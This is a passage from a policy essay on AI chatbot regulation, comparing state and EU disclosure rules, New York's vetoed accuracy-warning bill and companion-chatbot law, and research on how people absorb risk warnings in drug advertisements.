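McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined a batch of similar chatbot bills and found that all but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could cover those of Meta and Google. Whiteboard Advisors' *State policymakers move to regulate AI chatbots companions* (2026) also says that most comparable laws leave out chatbots embedded in larger platforms, and that Georgia's approach puts Meta and Google "squarely in scope".

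There is a reasonable case for exempting some embedded chatbots, since an assistant that helps people find spreadsheet settings doesn't need a suicide protocol. But an exemption based on where a chatbot sits, rather than what people use it for, gives odd results. A teenager who confides in a chatbot inside a social network might get no reminders, while one who uses a stand-alone app with a tenth of the users would get them. The exemption would also let the companies with the most users disclose the least.

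### The warning that New York almost required

New York came close to requiring every generative AI system (AI that produces text, images or other content) to warn users that its output may be wrong. In 2024 Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against a number of state lawmakers. Two of them, Clyde Vanel and Kirsten Gonzalez, responded by introducing the bill.

The New York State Legislature's *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025) required a system's owner, licensee or operator to display a clear and conspicuous notice on the user interface that its outputs "may be inaccurate". An early version called for a warning that outputs may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate", but the final text dropped "inappropriate". The penalty was up to $1,000 per violation, and each user who did not get the notice counted as a separate violation. A service that failed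 to show it to 100,000 users could therefore have faced up to $100 million in penalties.

On 9 March 2026, New York's legislature voted almost unanimously for a bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings (Troutman Pepper Locke, *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November. Trade groups representing firms such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied the governor about it (Campbell, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, 2026).

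Hochul objected that the bill took a "one-size-fits-all approach" and would have applied to artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, which might violate free-speech protections. Her point about scope was fair, because the definition covered images, video and audio, so even a program that draws fantasy art would have needed a notice that its output may be inaccurate. The Business Council's *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)* similarly objected that the duty applied whether or not a system posed any real risk of harm. A narrower bill could cover only systems that answer factual questions, but the same chatbot often writes poems and explains tax forms.

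A weaker objection came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, which complained in a letter asking for a veto that words such as "consistently" and "inappropriate" were vague. CCIA (2026) was quoting the earlier version, and neither word appears in the text that passed. The group's better objections were that systems that only speak have no screen to put a notice on, and that people who see a warning constantly learn to ignore it, a problem known as alert fatigue.

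The bill would have changed little on most people's screens, because ChatGPT already displays such a line. Campbell notes that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's X, puts its warning in the terms of service, not where users type. The bill's main effect would have been to stop companies from hiding or removing the line. Vanel hopes to reach a compromise with the governor in 2027.

No other state appears to have enacted a general accuracy warning, and neither has Congress, which Levy describes as doing little to regulate AI. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, comes close. It would make chatbots regularly tell users that they are not human and do not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. This warning is more useful than "may be inaccurate" because it names the situations in which a user should go to someone else.

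### The European rule

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people, not only companions, so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Providers don't have to give notice where this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", and certain systems used in law enforcement are exempt. The notice must be clear and reach people no later than their first interaction. Unlike New York, the EU doesn't require providers to repeat it every three hours.

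Article 50 also requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Organisations that publish deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings) must disclose that the content is artificial. The same applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Organisations that use a system to read people's emotions must tell those people about it. Companies that breach these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

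These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to delay other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk systems. They also gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, but they did not postpone the chatbot notice.

Article 50 doesn't require a company to tell users that its chatbot may invent facts or flatter them. European consumer law does prohibit misleading omissions, which means leaving out information that an average consumer needs to make an informed decision. This duty is broader than anything in American law on deception, and a regulator could perhaps use it against an AI advertisement that hid a serious limitation. But the standard is general and doesn't specify which risks an advertisement must mention or how prominently.

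### What companies say without being made to

The accuracy warnings people see today are mostly voluntary. The standard one is the small "can make mistakes" line near the text box. Companies chose its wording and type size and can change either.

AI models include medical disclaimers in their answers far less often than they used to. Sonali Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, including mammograms and chest X-rays, and searched the answers for disclaimers. The share of answers to written questions that included one fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025. For images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025. The researchers counted only statements that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice, so an answer that merely suggested seeing a doctor did not count. They examined only the models' answers,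 so they would not have counted a permanent disclaimer at the bottom of an app's screen either.

The decline may have happened because the models improved a great deal over those years and a disclaimer on every answer is tiresome. Companies may also have had a commercial motive. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people use AI and did not take part in the study, told O'Donnell in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* that dropping disclaimers may be a way to win trust as companies compete for users. Both explanations could be true, since a company that believes its model has become reliable will find it easy to remove a sentence that puts customers off.

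A disclaimer's position matters as well as its wording. Google has said that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, tell people when it is important to seek expert advice. Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the Guardian found no such disclaimer when users first saw medical advice. It appeared only if they clicked to see more, below the extra text, so someone who read just the first lines about a drug dose would miss it.

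A company that voluntarily attaches a frank warning to its health answers may lose users to a rival that looks more confident, which is the usual argument for making disclosure compulsory. So far, legislators have mostly required companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. That notice is unlikely to lose a company much business, because most users already know.

No US federal or state rule appears to require an AI company that advertises a product's benefits to state its main risks in the same ad. For example, the FTC could have objected to Google's Super Bowl ad if Gemini couldn't furnish an empty room as shown, but that wouldn't have added risk information to the ad. Neither would the state companion laws or Article 50, which apply when somebody uses a chatbot, or New York's vetoed notice, which would have appeared on the chatbot's screen.

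## Three answers: warn the public, inform specialists, or regulate the product

On 28 October 2026, Levy reports, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that regulates the product itself by forbidding companion chatbots from using flattery on children. Twenty-three days later she vetoed a bill that would have required AI systems to warn everyone that their output may be inaccurate.

Lawmakers have roughly three ways to address a product's risks: make the seller warn the public, make it give detailed information to specialists, or regulate the product itself. American drug law does all three. Ads state the main risks, doctors read the label, and the FDA decides which drugs may go on sale. AI law has so far done a little of each, and people who favour one option often think the others are wasted effort.

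### Warn the public

The FDA made the case for public warnings in its 2023 rule on the major statement. Its first argument was that drug companies have ample business reasons to show their products in a positive light, but those reasons don't ensure that they explain the risks clearly. The same is true of companies that sell chatbots.

Some economists reply that a seller's silence should worry buyers. If buyers assumed the worst about every product whose maker disclosed nothing, all makers except the worst would have a reason to disclose. But buyers often don't make that assumption, as Bubb (2015) points out in *TMI?*. Before a 1990 law made nutrition labels compulsory, companies typically put them on low-fat salad dressings and left them off fatty ones, so shoppers couldn't tell a fatty dressing from a very fatty one.

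The FDA also argues that a true benefit claim can mislead when the risks don't come across. It cites research in which some consumers wrongly believed that companies can't advertise drugs with serious side effects. An ad that glosses over the risks will reassure those viewers. A parent who assumes that a chatbot advertised on national television has passed a government safety test is making the same kind of mistake.

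Only patients can make some decisions, such as whether to fill a prescription. They also know things their doctor may not, such as which supplements they take and which side effects they could live with. Senator Pat Roberts, who sponsored the 2007 requirement for clear risk statements, cited research that drug ads make people more likely to go to the doctor and ask thoughtful questions. He wanted those people to arrive with an accurate idea of the drug. This part of the case is arguably stronger for AI, because people can use a chatbot without a prescription and make nearly all their decisions alone.

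Many people would add that buyers have a right to know about risks whether or not they use the information. A patient can complain that a company hid the risk of heart attacks if it gave no warning, but not if the patient ignored one. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), who oppose most mandated disclosure, acknowledge the appeal of a right to know in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They cite a large study in which 83% of patients wanted to hear of any serious side effect of a treatment, however rare, though they think people would ask for less if they knew how much they were asking for.

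If all this is right, the law should make sellers state their products' main risks in plain words wherever they advertise the benefits.

Lawmakers have applied parts of this reasoning to AI. Vanel and Gonzalez's accuracy notice, which Hochul vetoed, and Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act would both make companies disclose limitations they could otherwise omit. But both put the warning on the chatbot, and neither would require ads to balance their claims. A drug-style rule would go much further. Suppose an ad shows a father asking a chatbot how much fever medicine to give his daughter. Under fair balance, the narrator would have to say, as clearly as he praised the chatbot, that it can confidently give a wrong dose and that parents should check the packet.

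### Inform specialists

Few parents could do much with a system card full of test results. The case for publishing it anyway is that other people can.

In *Full Disclosure*, a study of 18 disclosure policies, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) observe that laws usually name "the public" as the audience for a disclosure, but in practice the users select themselves. Sometimes community groups, environmental campaigners or political parties act on everyone else's behalf and make complicated data usable. For example, a 1975 federal law requires banks to disclose the demographics of their mortgage lending. Few home buyers are likely to study the data, but community groups have used them to press banks for better practices.

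The argument for informing specialists about AI is that most users can't interpret the technical facts that best describe a model's risks, such as how often it invents a drug interaction or how it behaves in a safety test. A hospital's purchasing department, a journalist, an academic or a regulator can. They can then protect people who never see the figures, for example when the hospital buys a different system or a newspaper prints a comparison. On this view, the law should require detailed documents in a standard format, even if only a few hundred people read them.

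Writing the document may also change how the company operates. When Congress made factories report their toxic releases, companies had to measure and add up their pollution, often for the first time. Fung and colleagues note that companies may change their practices in response to what they learn this way, as well as to public pressure. An AI company that had to publish its chatbot's error rate on medical questions would first have to measure it.

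California has moved in this direction. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess how risky a model is for children, explain what they did about the dangers, and let an independent auditor check their compliance, according to Levy. The law relies on auditors for checks that few parents could do themselves.

One weakness of informing specialists is that they may not act for the rest of us. Fung and colleagues warn that groups that do so form only under demanding conditions, which legislators may not control. They also report that when an expert committee proposed that American hospitals publish their serious errors, large employers such as General Motors, which paid for many people's health care, preferred to negotiate with hospitals directly. That could get their own workers better care, but it wouldn't help anyone else learn which hospitals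 to avoid. A hospital chain that learns of an AI model's faults in a private negotiation could likewise keep them to itself.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that sophisticated readers can get the information without a mandate, and that consumer groups often rely on their own tests and on feedback from users. This is a fair point about AI, since anyone with an account can test a chatbot's answers. It is less persuasive about facts that only the company has, such as how many users talk to the chatbot about suicide in a given month.

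Fung and colleagues don't treat specialists as an excuse for unreadable documents. They think that information changes decisions only if its users value it, can understand it and get it when they are making the decision. They also list six conditions under which disclosure works best:

- A lack of information contributes substantially to the problem, and somebody can supply what is missing.
- People agree on how to measure improvement.
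- The facts are simple enough to communicate.
- The people who receive the facts have the will and the ability to choose better.
- The companies are able to improve.
- Society can accept that some people will end up better protected than others.

Leaded petrol didn't meet the last of these conditions. Congress could have required a label and let drivers choose, but it banned leaded petrol because lead can cause serious neurological damage in children and legislators wouldn't accept that some communities would be exposed to more of it than others. A chatbot that encourages children to keep secrets from their parents might fail the condition for the same reason, because a disclosure would mainly protect the children whose parents read it.

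### Regulate the product

Ben-Shahar and Schneider, law professors at Chicago and Michigan, think that mandated disclosure fails so regularly that lawmakers should stop reaching for it. They made the argument in their 2010 article and expanded it into a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Lawmakers under pressure after a scandal choose disclosure because it looks cheap, easy and effective, and because hardly anyone objects to it. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968, which makes lenders disclose interest rates and fees, passed the Senate by 92 votes to 0.
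2. The mandate then grows. Each new scandal suggests another fact to include, and there is little pressure to take anything out.
3. Companies have to turn the mandate into text. If the law is vague, they include too much, to be safe. If it dictates the words, lawmakers have to know exactly what people need to hear, and they are likeliest to know this when the public already knows it too.
4. Readers have to find the information, understand it and work out what it means for them. Many can't read or calculate well enough. Plain language helps less than one would hope, because it takes more words to explain something complicated.
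5. Each disclosure competes for attention with every other disclosure, and with the rest of life.
6. Disclosure works only if nearly all of these steps go well, so it usually fails.

The fifth step, which they call the accumulation problem, is their most original point. They imagine Chris Consumer, who reads every disclosure he comes across in a day. He reads the warnings on his vitamins and his toaster, 3,350 words of terms on a newspaper's website, and a two-page form about a flu shot that doesn't seem to address his one worry about it. The reading takes so long that he misses the first half of the evening's football game.

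Even a well-designed notice can fail when it competes with many others. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) describes a mortgage form that a federal agency simplified and that did well in laboratory tests. Real borrowers receive at least 50 forms when they complete a mortgage, and the improved form is just one of them. The article compares people's attention to a common pasture that each lawmaker uses without thinking about the others. An experiment that shows people one AI warning in isolation could therefore overstate how well it would work for someone who has already dismissed a cookie banner and accepted two sets of terms that morning.

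They also think disclosure does harm. Lawmakers who have passed a disclosure law may consider the problem solved and never take up a harder, more controversial measure. A court may uphold an oppressive contract term because the company disclosed it in the proper form. Much of the cost of complying is the same for a small company as for a large one, which makes it harder for new companies to compete. And written information does most for educated people, who need the least help.

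Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue against mandated disclosure, but they don't simply favour more regulation. They say that a rule that doesn't work doesn't necessarily need a replacement. Where one is needed, they suggest ratings, expert advice and sensible default settings, and they accept that governments will sometimes have to ban choices that too often end in disaster. People who want to regulate AI products can use the case against disclosure, but they also need their own premise that some of the risks are too serious to leave to users.

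### Replies to the case against disclosure

The Wharton professor Eric Orts replies, in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, that the book leaves out disclosure's successes, such as fuel economy figures for cars and companies' reports of their greenhouse gas emissions. He also objects to the book's picture of Apple's enormous iTunes terms, because private lawyers wrote many of those terms to protect the company and no regulator asked for them. That distinction matters for AI because companies chose the wording of most disclaimers that users now see. Some of Orts's other examples, such as passports and tax returns, are much weaker because they inform officials rather than people deciding what to buy.

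Bubb replies that a disclosure can work without informing anyone. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet is meant to put smokers off, whatever they know about the statistics. Bubb also cites a study of Starbucks, where customers bought 6% fewer calories per transaction after the shops posted calorie counts. A survey found no significant improvement in customers' knowledge of the counts, but more of them mentioned calories, health or nutrition when they explained their choices. A warning could therefore change behaviour even if it failed a comprehension test.

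But Bubb recognizes that this reply assumes somebody knows which direction a label should push people. If regulators do know, a ban or a product standard will often work better, and its effects will be easier to predict. For example, officials could forecast what fuel economy standards for cars would achieve, but admitted that they might not know how new fuel economy labels would affect buyers until the labels were in use. Bubb's point therefore supports some disclosures, but it also strengthens the case for regulating products.

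Bubb also rejects any general presumption against disclosure and prefers to test each rule. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that restaurant hygiene grades seem to have worked in Los Angeles. Similar grades in San Diego and New York City brought no health benefit, according to a later study that both sides discuss. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and a New York restaurant's score poorly predicted its later scores. Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that accurate summaries are hard to produce, while Bubb concludes that those two cities had bad inspection systems, which they could fix.

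Even sympathetic readers disagree about how often disclosure succeeds. Fung and colleagues studied eight American disclosure policies and judged six of them at least moderately effective. Bubb doubts that three quarters of all disclosure rules do that well. The eight were not a random sample, because Fung and colleagues chose policies that other researchers had already evaluated.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider are most convincing about long documents that companies hand to people who are busy with something else. Their argument is weaker against a letter grade in a restaurant window or a ten-word warning, which are too short to overload a reader but can still get lost among other notices.

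### Bans, design rules and lawsuits

Public Citizen petitioned the FDA in July 2026 to ban all drug advertising to patients. In Worst Pills, Best Pills, the group argues that the harms of these ads outweigh any benefits and that neither better rules nor stricter enforcement would reduce them enough. A misleading ad can run for months or years before the FDA sends a letter.

Much of the harm that Public Citizen describes doesn't come from missing information. In a 2020 survey of 1,744 American adults, 76% said they were likely to ask their clinician about advertised drugs, and 23% said they were likely to switch clinicians if they didn't get the brand they requested. A study of the 134 best-selling brand-name drugs found that companies spend more on advertising the drugs that add less clinical value. A longer list of side effects wouldn't obviously help with either problem.

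The petition is only a loose model for AI. If drug ads stopped, doctors would have fewer requests to resist and patients would still need a prescription, but anybody could open a chatbot even if chatbot ads stopped.

New York's October law regulates the product itself. It defines a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" and, from 1 January 2027, prohibits them when a companion chatbot talks to anyone under 18. The chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person, has emotions or has an actual relationship with the child. It may not send sexually explicit messages or encourage secrecy or unhealthy behaviour. The state attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, and the penalties can include paying damages, destroying data and shutting down the chatbot.

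The case for the New York law is that it makes the company remove messages in which a chatbot keeps telling a lonely 13-year-old that it misses her. A reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human leaves her to resist those messages herself. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that states are moving beyond basic disclosures to regulate how chatbots work.

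Gluck also thinks that several of the prohibited categories are broad or undefined, and that enforcers may struggle to distinguish ordinary responsiveness from illegal behaviour. Vagueness matters more in a ban than in a warning, because a ban can force a company to withdraw its product. Someone will have to decide, for example, whether a companion chatbot that calls a girl's poem lovely is flattering her, and a cautious company might make its chatbot cold to avoid breaking the law.

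Liability is a third way to act on the product. Courts make the company pay for the harm, and the company then decides how to prevent it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a discounted fare after travelling. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible.

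The ruling puts the burden on the party that can most easily prevent the mistake. Air Canada can connect its chatbot to its own fare rules once, whereas thousands of passengers would each have to check what it told them. Blanchard and colleagues describe two fixes of this kind, which are making the system draw its answers from verified documents and having a person review some answers before users see them. They also infer from the case that a disclaimer gives a company only limited protection from liability. If so, companies can't avoid responsibility simply by adding a disclaimer. Ben-Shahar and Schneider fear that disclosure would let companies do this, among other harms.

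Lawsuits are limited because they come after the harm and work best when the loss has a price, as a plane ticket does. A teenager who spent a year talking to a chatbot instead of her friends would find it much harder to prove what she lost. Courts also don't always hold the seller responsible. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filing documents with citations an AI had made up, because the lawyers should have checked them.

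### Against both mandates and bans

Some critics think that warnings and bans both do more harm than good. Zywicki expects the FDA's plan for longer risk lists to amount to a ban on drug ads. He argues that any ads that still ran would be full of medical jargon that no viewer could use, so patients would lose information either way. The FDA accepts that these ads are a major source of drug information for Americans. Zywicki also warns that the rule would give future governments a template for attacking the advertising of any lawful industry they dislike.

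Ambrose (2026) makes a related argument about chatbots in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Ambrose advises lawmakers not to rely on warning labels to educate users, and not to ban chatbots for all minors, restrict content or regulate time limits. Ambrose also tells them not to "scapegoat sycophancy", and New York's ban on flattery is close to the opposite of that advice. The worry is that broad rules would cut children off from useful tools without addressing the real dangers.

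Ambrose accepts that recent child suicides and violence show a clear need for effective regulation. The report proposes a device setting that signals to apps when the user is a child, better parental controls, and measures for conversations in which a child talks about suicide. It even proposes one mandatory disclosure, for paid content. That would give users a specific fact about what they are reading, unlike a general warning that chatbots make mistakes.

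Parental controls depend on parents finding the settings, understanding them and keeping them up to date, and the families who most need protection may be the least likely to do this. Ben-Shahar and Schneider make a similar criticism of mandated disclosure.

### What the disagreement turns on

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much a right to know matters if few people use it. Most of it depends on six questions that evidence or courts can help to answer:

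- **Do people take warnings in?** The FDA expects that a clear presentation will help people notice and understand a drug's risks. Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect most people to skip what they read, or to misunderstand it.
- **Do warnings change what people do?** Bubb's Starbucks example suggests that behaviour can change even when knowledge doesn't, so this needs its own test.
- **Does anyone use the technical documents?** If hospitals, journalists and regulators ignore model cards, they can't protect the people who were never going to read them.
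- **Do sellers respond?** A duty to publish could lead a company to improve its product, or only to hire someone to write the text.
- **Can anyone state an AI system's risks accurately?** Drug companies can take theirs from an approved label. If AI companies have nothing comparable, their warnings and documents may both be too vague to use.
- **Would the courts allow it?** Zywicki sees a conflict between longer mandated risk lists and the First Amendment, and an AI company could raise a similar objection to a compulsory warning.

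## Do people take in the risks stated in drug advertisements?

Researchers, many of them at the FDA itself, have run experiments that test whether people take in the risks stated in a drug ad.

"Taking in" a risk can mean several things. Suppose a man watches the ad for Migralto, the invented migraine pill. If he can say afterwards that the ad mentioned heart attacks, that is recall. Picking "heart attack" from a list of possible side effects is recognition, which is easier. If he understands that he shouldn't take the pill because he had a stroke last year, that is comprehension. If he thinks the drug is dangerous, that is perceived risk. If he tells his doctor about the stroke, that is behaviour.

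Most of the experiments have the same design. Researchers make several versions of an ad, randomly assign each person to one, and ask everyone the same questions. If one group's answers are better by a gap too big to be luck, the difference between the versions must have caused it.

### Hearing a risk and reading it

The best-known experiment is the FDA's Distraction Study, which tested whether the pictures and text on the screen affect what viewers learn from the narrator. The FDA's *Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Distraction on Consumer Understanding* (2011) describes a 75-second ad for Zintria, an invented blood pressure drug, which participants saw in a block of four ads. The study had 2,134 participants, all aged 40 or over, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers* on it. Half had been diagnosed with high blood pressure, and about a third had no education beyond high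 school.

The ads differed only in what was on the screen while the narrator read out the risks. Some showed his key words and phrases as text. The pictures varied in how cheerful they were and in whether they matched the risks or related to the benefits.

People who could read the risks while hearing them understood the risks better than other viewers did, and understood the benefits just as well. The pictures made no measurable difference to how well people understood the risks, although the FDA found some evidence that more cheerful pictures affected how people felt about the drug.

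The result for pictures is weak evidence that they are harmless. The FDA thinks participants may not have seen a clear difference between the more and less cheerful versions. If so, the study could hardly have detected the effect of cheerfulness. Public Citizen's *Comments to FDA on Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* argued that the study was poorly designed for detecting distraction and that policymakers shouldn't use it as a guide.

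The Distraction Study supports only one of the five standards in the FDA's 2023 rule, the one that requires text and speech together. Even for that standard, the FDA tested key phrases, while the rule also allows a complete transcript, which gives viewers much more to read in the same time. The study doesn't support the standard against distracting sounds and pictures, and it didn't test plain language or the narrator's pace. The FDA said in 2023 that the rule had a strong basis without the study, including research on music and scene changes.

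Some commenters on the rule wanted the FDA to test its standards before adopting them, and the agency replied that it already had enough information. That was reasonable for the text requirement, which several earlier studies also supported. But there appears to be no published experiment comparing ads made under the 2023 standards with older ones, so nobody knows how much the rule as a whole has improved understanding.

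Text on the screen also has to be big enough. In *Bigger Is Better, High Contrast Not So Much*, Paquin, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2020) showed an ad for an invented asthma drug, Zarins, to 1,210 adults in Tampa, Cincinnati and Los Angeles. They tested three sizes of text and two levels of contrast with the background, and people watched on either a television or a tablet. As is usual in drug ads, cheerful images accompany the spoken risks. While the narrator says that one of the drug's ingredients increases the risk of death from asthma problems, a father shouts encouragement to his daughter on her horse, and her mother joins him.

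Viewers noticed and remembered larger text more. Small text could also make the risks seem smaller relative to the benefits, so an advertiser can gain from shrinking the type even if it discloses every risk. Surprisingly, people noticed high-contrast text less than low-contrast text. Paquin and colleagues suspect that other features of the layout caused this, so the result is not a good reason to print warnings in low contrast.

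These were close to ideal viewing conditions. Each participant watched alone, wearing glasses if they needed them, and those watching on a television sat five feet from it. Someone making dinner with the television on will probably take in less.

### How many risks to list

In another experiment, FDA staff and the research firm RTI International tested whether people remember more of a shorter list of risks. They surveyed three groups of 500 people, who had depression, insomnia or high cholesterol (Mezher, 2017, *FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info in TV Drug Ads*). Each person saw an ad for a real drug for their condition (Abilify, Lunesta or Crestor).

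Some viewers saw the original risk statement, while others saw one that the researchers had cut down to risks that were serious and "actionable", meaning that a patient could do something about them. This reduced the number of risks from 17 to 8 in the Abilify ad, from 11 to 6 in the Lunesta ad and from 6 to 4 in the Crestor ad. Half of the versions also included a statement that the ad didn't list every risk.

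In all three groups, people who saw the short list recalled more of the serious, actionable risks. They were also better at recognising those risks in the Abilify and Lunesta groups, but not clearly so in the Crestor group. They recognised the drug's benefits more accurately too, again only for Abilify and Lunesta. The smaller effect for Crestor isn't surprising, since the researchers removed just two risks from that ad.

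The comparison slightly favors the short list because these scores counted only risks that appeared in both versions. The short Abilify ad omitted nine other risks, so viewers couldn't learn about them from it. Omitting them is worthwhile if they hardly matter, but not if they include the reason a particular viewer should avoid the drug.

The FDA has tested whether people look up risks that an ad omits, using online promotions, such as sponsored search links, that have room for only a few words. Its *Completed Research Projects* describes four experiments in which the promotion either stated a substantial risk or only linked to the risk information. Few participants clicked the link when they first saw it, and participants were more likely to recognise the risk if the promotion stated it. But once the researchers had drawn people's attention to the promotion, those who saw a risk stated there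 could be less likely to click through and read about the other risks.

Even people who reach the full list may not read it. *A mixed-methods approach to assessing actual risk readership on branded drug websites* (2016), a study led by Mariea Hoy of the University of Tennessee, tracked the eyes of 29 people as they used a website for an invented allergy drug. About 80% said they had read at least half of the risks, but the eye-tracker recorded little or no reading of them. Nearly half recalled none of the 12 risks on the site and nobody recalled more than four, according to The Medicine Maker. The sample is tiny, but the gap between what people said and what they did is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether they read warnings.

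Longer risk text isn't always worse in print ads. In an FDA experiment with print ads for overactive bladder and rheumatoid arthritis drugs, people spent more time on ads that had a long risk section or a brief summary, and in some cases they recalled more risks. An ad with both did no better. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Rx Drug Promo Study Answers $798,000 Question* adds that the effect on understanding was unclear.

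More explanation can also confuse readers. In *Effects of additional context information in prescription drug information sheets on comprehension*, Kelly, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2022) gave 1,119 American adults with rheumatoid arthritis or related conditions a handout about an invented drug. Some handouts included extra text that put the warnings and side effects in context, and people who received these understood the side effects less well than people whose handouts came without it.

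### When a longer list makes a drug seem safer

Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, argue that people who read a list of side effects do something close to averaging the harms. Adding a trivial side effect to a list of serious ones would then make the drug seem better. If people instead added up the harms, each new one would make the drug seem worse.

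Suppose a viewer rates the seriousness of suicidal thoughts at 7 out of 7, liver damage at 6, headache at 2 and dry mouth at 1. If the ad for one drug lists only the first two, the average is 6.5. If the ad for another drug lists all four, the average is (7 + 6 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4 = 4. The second drug gets the milder rating even though it is worse, with the same two serious side effects and two additional ones.

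Sivanathan and Kakkar tested this in six experiments with 3,059 Americans. In one of them, 804 people listened to a real commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard all 78 seconds, and the others heard a version without the three seconds in which the narrator mentions nausea, dry mouth and constipation. On a seven-point scale, people rated the severity of the side effects at 5.43 after hearing the full ad and 5.62 after hearing the shorter one.

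The gap was wider when people read about the drugs. Severity ratings with and without the minor side effects were 4.09 and 4.41 for Lunesta, 5.33 and 5.74 for Abilify, and 5.13 and 5.47 for Concerta, which treats attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Sivanathan and Kakkar pooled their results and found a gap of 0.285 standard deviations, which is fairly small. A typical person who sees only the serious side effects gives a higher severity rating than about 61% of people who see the full list. If minor side effects made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

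Pure averaging would produce a much bigger drop, like the 2.5-point drop in the example. So people evidently give minor side effects less weight than major ones, but more than they should.

In the Cymbalta experiment, people who heard the full ad correctly recalled more of the major side effects than people who heard a shorter list (3.18 against 2.78 on average), yet they rated the drug as less severe. This suggests that losing track of the serious side effects doesn't explain the lower ratings. A researcher who had measured only recall would have concluded that the longer list worked better.

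That recall result seems to conflict with the FDA's short-list study, in which people remembered more after a shorter list. The amount of extra material may explain the difference. The Cymbalta ad added three side effects in three seconds, while the long Abilify ad added nine risks.

Dilution seems easy to reduce. In another experiment, 604 people read about an invented sleeping pill whose four serious side effects included memory loss and suicidal thoughts. They rated its severity at 5.85 when the text listed only those four and at 5.52 when it also listed headache and dry mouth. When Sivanathan and Kakkar put the serious ones in large, bold, red type, the rating for the full list rose to 5.84. In a spoken advertisement, the narrator could say which risks are the most serious and pause before listing the rest, but nobody seems to have tested whether that would have the same effect.

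Sivanathan and Kakkar also say that dilution makes drugs more attractive, but their evidence for this is weaker. In the Cymbalta, Lunesta and sleeping-pill experiments, people who got the full list did not find the drug significantly more attractive than people who got the short one did. They found only an indirect effect, in which people who rated the side effects as less severe liked the drug more. But they didn't randomly assign people's opinions about severity, so something else, such as a general trust in medicines, could explain why the same people saw the side effects as less severe and liked the drug more.

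The Migralto ad lists nausea, dizziness and tiredness soon after heart attack. On this evidence, cutting those three side effects would make the drug seem slightly more dangerous. That could make viewers' judgment of the risk more or less accurate, depending on how often Migralto causes heart attacks.

### What numbers add

A Lipitor ad claimed that the drug "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives the figures behind the claim. Over four years, 2.8% of people had a stroke without Lipitor and 1.5% had one with it (the article swaps the two groups by mistake).

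Over four years, about 28 out of 1,000 people would have a stroke without the drug and 15 would have one with it. Thirteen people avoid a stroke, and the other 987 take the pill without that benefit. The absolute reduction is 1.3 percentage points (2.8 minus 1.5). The relative reduction is 46% (1.3 divided by 2.8), which is the ad's "nearly half". Both figures are correct, but "nearly half" sounds far more impressive to anyone who doesn't know how rare strokes were to begin with. Schwartz and Woloshin say numerous studies have found that patients and doctors overestimate a drug's benefit when they see only the relative figure.

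Readers also need absolute numbers to judge harms. In the trials of Abilify for depression, 25% of patients on the drug developed akathisia, a severe restlessness that makes it hard to keep still, compared with 4% on a placebo. That is roughly a sixfold increase, or 21 extra patients in every 100. A sixfold increase from one patient in 100,000 would hardly be worth mentioning. Abilify's print ad listed akathisia alongside headache, dizziness and nausea, so readers could easily mistake it for a minor complaint.

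Schwartz and Woloshin's alternative is the Drug Facts Box, a one-page summary built around a table. For each outcome, good or bad, the table shows what percentage of people experienced it with the drug and without it. They and their colleague H. Gilbert Welch tested the box in two randomised trials published in 2009.

One trial used two heartburn drugs with invented names and real data. Wiencke, in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, reports that 109 people saw ads with drug info boxes and 122 saw ads with the standard list of risks and side effects. In the box group, 70% correctly identified one drug as "a lot more effective" than the other, compared with 8% of the control group. When they had to choose a drug, 68% of the box group and 31% of the control group chose the better one.

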